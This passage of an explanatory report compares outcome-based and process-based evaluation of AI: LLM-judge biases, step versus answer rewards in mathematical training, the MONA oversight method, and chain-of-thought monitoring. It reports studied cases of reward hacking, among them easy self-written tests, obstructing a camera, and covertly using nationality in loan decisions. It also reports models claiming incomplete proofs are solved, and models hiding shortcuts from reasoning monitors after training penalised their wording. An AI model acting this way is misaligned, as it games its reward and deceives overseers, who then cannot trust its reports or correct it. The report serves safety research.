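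Part of the response to failure may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the record did not show whether failures were independent, so a recent failure could mean that the tool had stopped working. The effect was 18.1 percentage points in those tasks and 4.2 points where the record ruled this out. Only the smaller figure is clear evidence of a mistake. The effect was reliably below 10 points in all five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but reached 35 points in one of the other models.

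### Copying recorded decisions

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, asked models to approve or deny refunds and claims under written rules. The models also saw three similar past cases and the decision recorded for each. A recorded decision does not show whether it turned out well, so copying it is not outcome bias in the strict sense.

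In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a game that had lost an advertised feature. When the past cases were marked "deny", DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six attempts. When Yao and colleagues changed only those marks to "approve", it approved the refund in all six. One of the past cases concerned in-game currency, which the rules excluded from refunds, so when that case was marked "approve", the model was following a record that contradicted the rules.

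The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate for 65 borderline requests. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Facts of the past cases favour approval | Facts of the past cases favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points on average. But without recorded decisions, DeepSeek's approval rate was 26.2 points lower when the past cases were strong than when they were weak, perhaps because a borderline request looks worse beside strong ones. The drop was about the same for requests that human reviewers thought DeepSeek should approve, so DeepSeek was not just denying more of the requests that deserved denial.

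### Fluent advice

A judge who does not know the results may reward advice for sounding good. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) used the records of 800 Open University students to test AI systems that advise on which students need help. On day 56 of the course, GPT-4o recommended action for 73% of the students, but Atkinson's reference rule called for it for only 29.9%, so at least 43% of the students received a recommendation that was unnecessary under the rule. Yet a standard LLM judge gave higher scores to confident explanations of why a student needed a tutor than to a brief, correct "no action".

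Atkinson proposes Outcome-Q, a method that scores advice against the reference rule instead. The study does not show that the fluent advice led to worse results, because no student received it. The reference rule is also Atkinson's own, and it uses each student's final result. Suppose that on day 56 a student has a 40% chance of failing, but later passes. Offering help could have been a sensible precaution, but a rule that uses the final result may count it as a mistake. Outcome-Q could therefore have outcome bias itself. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues more generally that results measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker could have learned the true probabilities.

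Atkinson, who works for the AI company Verificate, found that models trained on the rule's decisions matched it much better than GPT-4o did. This is unsurprising, because GPT-4o had never been shown the rule.

### What hiding information can fix

Hiding a model's name removes any direct effect of the name, but the judge can still react to the answer's style. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, the typical accuracy of the 2026 LLM judges fell from 97% to 30%. Some of that fall may be justified, because the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear.

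Hiding a result usually works better than telling a judge to ignore it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing LLM judges an earlier score can distort their own scores. In the case it tested, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. Nakayashiki told the models that wrote the lessons to judge each decision by what the agent had known beforehand, but this reduced choices of the worse tool only from 11.6% to 7.5%. Giving the models the same instructions after success and failure, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, reduced those choices to 3.1%.

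Yao and colleagues tested the effect of hiding recorded decisions by making a quarter of them wrong. Random errors shifted DeepSeek's decisions by 18.3 points, and hiding all the recorded decisions cut the shift to 2.9. When the errors were concentrated in the past cases most similar to new requests, hiding the decisions cut the shift from 40.2 points to 16.7. For these concentrated errors, having a model decide the past cases again from their facts worked better, cutting the shift to between 4.9 and 9.8 points. Hiding results also has a drawback when they are the best evidence available.

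### Swapping the order and adding judges

LLM judges can also favor an answer because it comes first or second. Swapping the two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance, but only 1% to 6% of those of the 2026 LLM judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that reversing the order still changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, a recent model. If a judge gives probabilities, an evaluator can cancel this bias by asking in both orders and averaging the results, which takes twice as many queries. Averaging does not remove a bias toward famous names, because that bias is present in both orders.

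A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. The table shows this for five judges who are each right 80% of the time and decide by majority. It uses the model that Yang and colleagues used to predict a panel's accuracy from the correlation between its members' errors.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 94% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
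| 0.7 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 80% |

When Yang and colleagues sampled the same model several times, the correlations between samples were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. With correlations that high, four extra votes add almost nothing. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar overlap between decision models and the 2026 LLM judges. When a cue changed one judge's verdict, it also changed the other's 27% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same.

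## Mathematical reasoning: rewarding each step or only the answer

An LLM judge can overlook bad reasoning when the final answer is right. Developers can overlook it too when they train a model in mathematics by rewarding only its answers. This method has still worked very well on problems with a single numerical answer. A proof has no such answer to check, so developers now also train models to grade whole arguments, or have a computer check them.

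### What each method rewards

The simplest outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, adds up a score for each step:

process reward = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ

Suppose a cook buys 5 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 18. How many eggs are left? One model solves this correctly. A second makes two errors that cancel out, and a third multiplies correctly but subtracts incorrectly. The table gives each correct step a score of 1.

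| Working | Answer | Outcome reward | Step scores | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60, then 60 − 18 = 42 | Right | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 5 × 12 = 50, then 50 − 18 = 42 | Right | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 5 × 12 = 60, then 60 − 18 = 32 | Wrong | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The solution with cancelling errors gets the same outcome reward as a perfect solution, but it gets the lowest process reward, below a solution with the wrong answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check solutions, counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error. A model that wrote 5 × 12 = 50 and then 50 − 18 = 32 would get no credit for subtracting correctly.

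A computer can compare an answer with an answer key, but it has no simple rule for scoring a step written in ordinary language. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared two kinds:

- An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) learns from solutions in which every step has the same label, "correct" if the final answer was right and "incorrect" if it was wrong. At each step, it predicts the chance that the solution will end in the right answer.
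- A process-supervised reward model (PRM) learns from labels that show whether the steps so far are correct. People find the first major mistake in a solution, and every step from there on counts as incorrect.

The ORM's labels can be wrong for individual steps. In the third solution above, 5 × 12 = 60 is labeled "incorrect" because of the later mistake. But if 90 of 100 solutions containing that step end in the right answer, the ORM should learn to score it at about 90%. It should give 5 × 12 = 50 a very low score because few solutions recover from that error. A reward model can therefore learn a lot about steps from answers alone. Math-Shepherd, which *LeanPRM* (2026) describes, deliberately uses this by rating a step by how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from there.

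To compare whole solutions, a PRM's step scores must be combined into one number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) multiplied them in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. This penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 95% each give 60%, barely more than the 59% for a three-step solution with two steps at 95% and a doubtful one at 65%. Using the lowest step score instead would favour the longer solution, by 95% to 65%.

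### Two early studies

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used grade-school word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. They trained some models to imitate solutions written by people, a process-based method, and others only on whether their answers were right. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers selected one by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model. People then checked the reasoning behind right answers.

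| Training | How the researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but models trained only on answers were much more likely to reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the people checking it often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both checkers saw it, and 31.7% if one checker was enough. Some of the errors were harmless. One model correctly calculated that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every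 day".

The ORM learned to judge steps, although its training labels were based only on answers. Its predictions matched people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. When they based the training reward on the ORM's scores instead of the answers, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

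Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a clearer advantage for step labels in a study released in 2023. They used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and models built on GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, whereas Uesato and colleagues had labels for only 1,560 solutions. For each of 500 test problems, each reward model picked the solution it rated highest out of 1,860. The PRM's pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time and the ORM's 72.4%, while the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time.

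The PRM and the ORM were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, using labels from the large PRM instead of people. Step labels still worked better than whole-solution labels. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked better than labels based on the answer key, which mark bad reasoning as correct whenever the final answer is right.

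The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Using the same trained model, Uesato and colleagues got 0.7 percentage points fewer wrong answers with their PRM than with their ORM. With 1,319 test questions, the margin of error on that difference is up to about 2.7 points, so their results are consistent with a modest PRM advantage. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, far more labels and harder problems. They also gave the reward models many more solutions to choose from, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. A PRM can add little if the ORM has already learned to spot bad steps in easy problems, but a wrong answer to a long, hard problem reveals much less about which step failed.

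Lightman and colleagues used the rewards only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A reward model that is good at choosing solutions can still work poorly for training.

### Training on answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed how much a large model could learn from answers alone. To train a version called R1-Zero, the researchers had it write 16 solutions to each question and rewarded right answers and the required format. They did not reward or penalize the reasoning itself. Each solution's effect on training depended on how it compared with the other 15:

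advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right and all have the required format, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A solution that reaches the right answer through errors that cancel out also gets +1.73. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. This happens 85% of the time on a question the model solves in 1% of its attempts, so the method requires a model that is already fairly capable. DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models did not produce meaningful improvement.

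R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches without being taught to. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the answer reward penalized neither problem. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, although this slightly lowered performance.

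DeepSeek had tried PRMs and gave three reasons for dropping them:

1. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be unreliable, and people cannot label enough steps.
3. A model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking), so developers have to keep retraining the reward model.

DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used theirs. The third reason applies to all learned judges, including ORMs, which DeepSeek also avoided for reasoning tasks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore proposes using programs to check steps where possible, since a program can apply a fixed rule instead of predicting what a human judge would think.

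### Right answers and weak proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested whether models that did well on numerical answers could also write proofs. They gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each. Experienced competitors graded each proof out of seven, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, and the original R1 averaged 2.0. Seven of the 11 models scored below 5%. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. They often assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, which can produce the right number but is not a proof. QwQ correctly worked out that the answer to one problem was all even numbers, but then boxed "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blamed training that rewards a clearly marked final answer.

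These scores do not show how often the models reached right answers on other tests through bad reasoning. Olympiad problems are harder than AIME problems, and most of these six did not ask for a numerical answer. Uesato and colleagues checked the reasoning behind right answers, which is more direct evidence, though their problems were much easier. The graders also knew more about where the proofs came from for five models added later, including the top four, so reputation could have affected those scores.

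The results no longer reflect what AI can do. In July 2026, AI got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to LRT's *Dirbtinis intelektas pasiekė 100 proc. rezultatą prestižinėje matematikos olimpiadoje* (2026). The next month, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented AI results that settled or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems.

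Petrov and colleagues also tried replacing the human graders with models. OpenAI's o3-mini gave QwQ's proofs 23.8 points, but the human graders had given them 1.2. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, came closer to the human scores but was biased towards OpenAI's models, giving their proofs 41.3% more points. Developers could not safely use scores from judges like these as a reward, because a model could learn to write proofs that merely looked convincing.

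### Training a model to grade proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) trained a better grader. They argued that rewarding final answers has two basic limits. A model can reach a right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and many theorems have no final answer to check.

Their grader, or verifier, reads a whole proof, lists its problems and scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). This avoids having to divide the proof into steps. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned a higher reward the closer its score came to theirs:

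reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

But this rewarded the verifier only for its own final answer, the score, so it could score a bad proof correctly while inventing errors. Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, a meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reported were real and justified its score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier itself was used to measure the improvement.

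Next, they trained a model to write a proof and then assess it. The verifier's score for the proof provided 76% of the reward, and the accuracy and quality of the self-assessment provided the other 24%. If a proof is worthless, a model that claims it is perfect gets 0, while one that explains what is wrong with it can get 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. This rewards the model for admitting failure, which the models in *Proof or Bluff?* hardly ever did.

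The finished system wrote 64 proofs for each hard problem, checked each one 64 times and kept revising the best. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. Shao and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model on final answers, so these results show that grading proofs can work, but not how much it improves on rewarding only final answers.

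### Checking proofs by computer

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from fixed rules. This largely removes the choice between rewarding the process and rewarding the outcome. Even if a developer rewards a model only when the whole proof passes, errors that cancel out cannot earn a reward, because the proof passes only if every step is valid. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

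Formal checking has become important for new mathematics. The news site AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page reports that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude posted a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed checking in under 48 hours. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results, along with Lean versions of proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

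Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, and a small gap can make Lean reject a proof that is otherwise sound. *LeanPRM* uses Lean to label steps and then trains a reward model that reads only ordinary language. This addresses DeepSeek's second objection to PRMs, because developers no longer need people to label every step. The reward model only predicts whether a step is right, so a model trained with it could still exploit its mistakes.

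*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) has a language model split a proof into the smallest possible deductions and mark each one as verified, open or flawed. A step that the model cannot confirm stays open unless the model identifies a specific error, which is required to mark it as flawed. The model also may not replace a weak argument with a better one. Otherwise, when the theorem is known to be true, the model could repair the proof and credit the writer with the repair.

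### Steps against answers in 2026

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), the most direct recent comparison, trained a small language model on GSM8K with different mixtures of the two rewards.

| Reward | Right answers on 1,319 test questions |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% |
| Answers only | 53.75% |
| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.30% |
| 50% steps, 50% answers | 57.40% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.10% |
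| Steps only | 63.73% |

Rewarding each step produced about ten percentage points more correct answers than rewarding only the final answer. The choice of test questions gives a margin of error of about four points, so it is very unlikely to explain the gap. But the 10% mixture did worse than rewarding only the answer, which is odd if step rewards help. Training runs can differ by chance, as can the way two rewards combine, so the ten-point lead may not be typical. The result also comes from a small model and easy problems, so it does not contradict DeepSeek's experience with a much larger model and a long training run, which gave the model more opportunity to exploit a reward model.

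*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that step scores can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers. Its method, PROGRS, subtracts the average step score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score, so that on average they gain nothing. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7, for example, become +0.1 and −0.1. The model can still learn which wrong solution was better, but the final answer determines which solutions count as wrong. PROGRS improved accuracy on several mathematics tests, but it requires answers that a computer can check.

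### Why mathematics suits both methods

In mathematics, a right answer is strong evidence of good reasoning because luck rarely produces one. A blind guess on the AIME has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, since the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 95% of the time and faulty reasoning 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a right answer then multiplies the odds that the reasoning was sound by 19. This raises an initial probability of 50% to 95%, compared with 57% after one success in the earlier example of ordinary decisions. In Uesato and colleagues' table, 80.2% to 96.5% of right answers came from sound reasoning, depending on the method.

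Developers can also easily repeat the test. Lightman and colleagues had 1,860 attempts at every problem, whereas a historian has one presidency to judge and a trader may have 42 days. When the answer alone is not enough, a mathematician or proof checker can usually determine whether a step is valid without knowing how the solution ends.

Uesato and colleagues expected the two methods to differ more in other fields. Errors in mathematics usually lead to wrong answers, but an assistant that manipulates its users might get higher satisfaction ratings, so rewarding results could encourage bad behaviour. Ought's safety argument for process-based oversight concerns this kind of gaming. However, steps are also harder to judge outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that it is often unclear whether a given action by an agent was correct, and that developers have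 to estimate this from the eventual outcome. These step labels can be affected by the same luck as the outcomes.

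## Overseeing AI agents: approving plans and grading written reasoning

An AI agent that writes software or manages a budget may take hundreds of actions before anyone sees a result, and no proof checker can verify that each action was right. Developers can have an overseer approve each action before its consequences appear, or inspect the agent's written reasoning. In small experiments, approval removed the incentive for tricks that take several steps. Reading an agent's reasoning is a good way to find misbehaviour, but penalising the agent for what it writes can make the misbehaviour harder to see.

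### The case for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued for process-based oversight in a 2022 essay, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Their first argument concerns tasks whose results come late or never. Developers can quickly measure whether a video keeps people watching or a message persuades them, so training on results soon makes AI good at these tasks. But they can't wait 30 years to train a system on the long-term effects of a vaccine or a policy. Stuhlmüller and Byun want AI to help with such long-term questions too, partly because people will need that help to manage AI itself.

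They propose breaking a long task into short ones that a person can judge separately. Suppose someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. A system could clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A supervisor can correct any of these steps without waiting to see whether the person's health improves.

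Their second argument is that measures of long-term success can be gamed. No such measure can fully distinguish things that are good from things that only seem good, and the easiest way to raise the score might be to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution. Stuhlmüller and Byun think people could avoid this by building systems from parts whose roles they understand and judging each part on how well it performs its role.

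The first argument is hard to dispute where no results exist, but it works only if people have reason to trust the process. Researchers trust randomised trials partly because they have seen weaker methods give wrong answers, so even this trust depends on results from other cases. There is no equally well-tested procedure for making 30-year policy forecasts.

### Are outcomes easier to specify?

Some critics reply that complex processes are harder to understand than outcomes. Someone who knows what result a system was trained to achieve, and in what setting, may predict its behaviour better than that of a program with thousands of lines of rules. If so, people should spend their limited time defining the desired result more carefully. The argument is persuasive for a game such as Go, where winning is all the designer wants, but it doesn't help when the result arrives too late to train on,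 however precisely someone defines it.

Process-based systems also face competition from systems trained on outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on a final measure almost always improves that measure, and that systems trained this way replaced more structured ones in vision and language. They hope process-based systems could resist this pressure by rejecting changes that make their parts harder to understand. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Ought's essay asked why the people running such a system would keep that rule when dropping it would improve results.

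The commenter thought cost might do more to keep modular systems in use. A company building a robotic arm could combine a general vision network with a general action network and share the cost of training them with many other users. Another commenter replied that companies also have a selfish reason to care about process, since a system trained only on results may fail in unfamiliar conditions. The success of training on final answers alone in mathematics suggests that the pressure to use outcomes is strong, at least where results are quick and easy to check.

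### How MONA works

In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned process-based oversight into a training method for agents. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, which can be single-step, needing only one bad action, or multi-step, needing at least two actions that achieve little separately but succeed together.

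Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards later

MONA replaces the second term with a judgement:

reward now + overseer's approval now

Training works as follows.

1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a plan or a set of tests.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task and scores it, without seeing what happens next.
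3. Training makes the action more or less likely according to this score and any immediate reward.
4. The agent moves on to its next action. Whatever reward it earns there has no effect on how training treats the previous one.

The agent can still carry out a long plan, but only because the overseer approves of each step. The overseer judges each action before its result is known, so good or bad luck in the result can't change the action's score.

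Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program itself. It can choose thorough tests, or tests so easy that almost any program would pass.

| Tests | Overseer's score for the tests | Later score for the program | Ordinary training counts | MONA counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Too easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they score 0.1 points lower now but gain 0.4 later. To prevent this, the overseer would have to recognise how much damage easy tests do and score them more than 0.4 points below the thorough ones. Under MONA, scoring them even slightly lower is enough. If the overseer scored both equally, the agent would have no reason to switch from either kind to the other.

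Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to choose an action for its effect on later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the current action look good to the overseer, so MONA does not prevent flattery or persuasive but bad proposals. A model could also pursue a multi-step hack because of something it learned elsewhere in training.

### Three experiments with known tricks

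In the first experiment, which resembled the example above, Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. The model earned a reward for writing valid and correct tests, however easy they were, and then for writing code that passed them. Ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA, but its programs were poor and did worse than MONA's on a separate set of high-quality tests.

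In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

The agent with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing wrong. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, that agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent's score was about the best possible without using nationality, so someone comparing only the scores would have preferred the agent that discriminated.

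The monitor's penalty probably did not cause the hidden use of nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. If so, the reward for correct decisions was enough to encourage the hidden use.

The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent had to push one of two blocks into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a block in the hole, but the agent could obstruct the camera's view and score twice. Each block earned 1 point and each move subtracted 0.01, so obstructing the camera raised the total score if it took fewer than 100 extra moves. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to obstruct the camera.

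The overseer's approval in the grid came from a strategy that already did the right thing. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents had to plan further ahead to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, there was a planning distance at which agents did well without using the trick. But the researchers knew what the trick was and when it began to appear. A developer who doesn't know which tricks are possible would have trouble choosing a safe distance.

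These experiments show that the mechanism works when a multi-step trick exists. They are weaker evidence about real work, because two of them had only two steps, the third used a toy grid, and the researchers built a trick into each.

### When approval depends on results

An overseer might want to try out an action first to judge it better. In the example with two kinds of tests, they could have another model write a program, see how well it does and add that score to their approval. The easy tests would then get 1.7 and the thorough ones 1.4, so MONA would reward the trick again.

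Farquhar and colleagues found this problem in the loan experiment when they based approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent learned to write applications that led the copy to use nationality. The researchers list six ways to form approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms approval | Main drawback |
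|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Misses good actions whose value the overseer can't see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a trick's high reward without reporting the trick |
| Finishes the task in a simulation or the real setting | The agent may lead the overseer to complete a trick unknowingly |
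| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Rewards any trick that works in the simulation |
| Uses the agent's real result | Is the same as ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases. The prediction market shows that judging an action before its result is known is not enough, because traders who accurately predict a flawed measure will put a high price on an action that exploits the flaw. The overseer has to ask whether the action would be good rather than whether it would score well.

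### The cost in capability

With a reliable overseer, agents trained with MONA lost little in these experiments except points they could have earned through tricks. The loss could be much larger in practice. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so MONA would have had trouble teaching it. The method excludes strategies that people can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent.

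An overseer may also know too little about a long project to judge the agent's proposals. Suppose an agent running a vaccine trial proposes asking one clinic how it stores its samples. The answer might save the trial, or the question might waste a day. An overseer who has not followed the work can't easily distinguish this question from many others that sound equally sensible. They could learn enough to judge it by repeating much of the agent's work, but then the agent would save them little time. This objection is strongest for long, complicated projects, where Stuhlmüller and Byun most want process-based oversight.

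Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off, and in January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems then in use. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that MONA would become more useful once agents could find strategies their overseers did not understand. Before then, it might suit cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable. Developers would also have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate, because MONA can't stop an agent from doing serious harm in a single step.

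### Reading reasoning and rewarding it

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This gives an overseer more to judge than the action alone. According to *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study, a second model that reads this reasoning can detect reward hacking in programming tasks far better than one that sees only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, in this way.

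Developers may then want to add the monitor's verdict to the training reward. But a model can avoid a penalty on its written reasoning by changing only what it writes. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and earns 1 point when it does, while a shortcut always earns 1 point. The developers subtract 0.5 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
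|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more reward than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut still earns the most. If the model seldom takes silent shortcuts at first, a little training might mainly increase honest attempts. This could explain why *CoT Monitoring* found that a small amount of this training made agents more capable and better aligned. With more training, the model has more chances to take a silent shortcut and be rewarded for it.

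*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar case at Google, in which a training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used terms related to hacking 61% less often over the course of the run, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

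If the 26% rise in these signs means the model took 26% more shortcuts, the figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start are as follows.

| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled while open ones fell by a tenth. A developer who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

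Google also had a comparable run in which the training signal no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, because a model can also find more shortcuts as it learns what earns a reward. The run with the penalty was small and was not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa gave it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

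Developers can make this mistake without noticing. *anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the cot*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. The post argues that this makes the model's reasoning much less trustworthy as a guide to its intentions. The Google run supports the concern, but it can't show how much exposure in 8% of episodes would change a different model.

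Rewarding steps in mathematics carries less of this risk because a grader can check whether each step is valid. There is no comparable check on a model's account of its own intentions, so a grader may reward an account for sounding reassuring whether or not it is true. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which kill the vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones.

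Developers can still act on what they read. If the reasoning reveals a loophole in a task, they can close it so that the shortcut no longer earns reward, whether or not the model mentions it. They can also block a dangerous action or ask a person to review it. But if they subtract points whenever a monitor objects to the reasoning, the model's wording affects its reward, even if they meant to penalize the action. Repeatedly retraining a model and keeping the version with the cleanest reasoning would put similar but weaker pressure on the wording.

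An agent's written reasoning can be incomplete even when it is left out of the reward. In Google's run, the model failed to mention about one shortcut in nine at the start, and the loan agent secretly used nationality even when the monitor rewarded it for being open. Developers therefore also need to check what an agent does, including with tests like changing the nationalities, which revealed the loan agent's discrimination without relying on its written reasons.

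## Judging an AI's conduct by its reasons: moral reasoning tests and an incident review

An agent's written reasoning can leave out part of what the agent is doing, but evaluators still need to know why it acts. A model that gives good advice by repeating familiar opinions may fail on an unfamiliar case, and an agent that harms nobody may only have been lucky. Researchers have tried to judge reasons by scoring models' arguments about moral dilemmas and by replaying real incidents with the evidence changed. Replays reveal more because they show which considerations affect what a model does.

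### Good answers and good reasons

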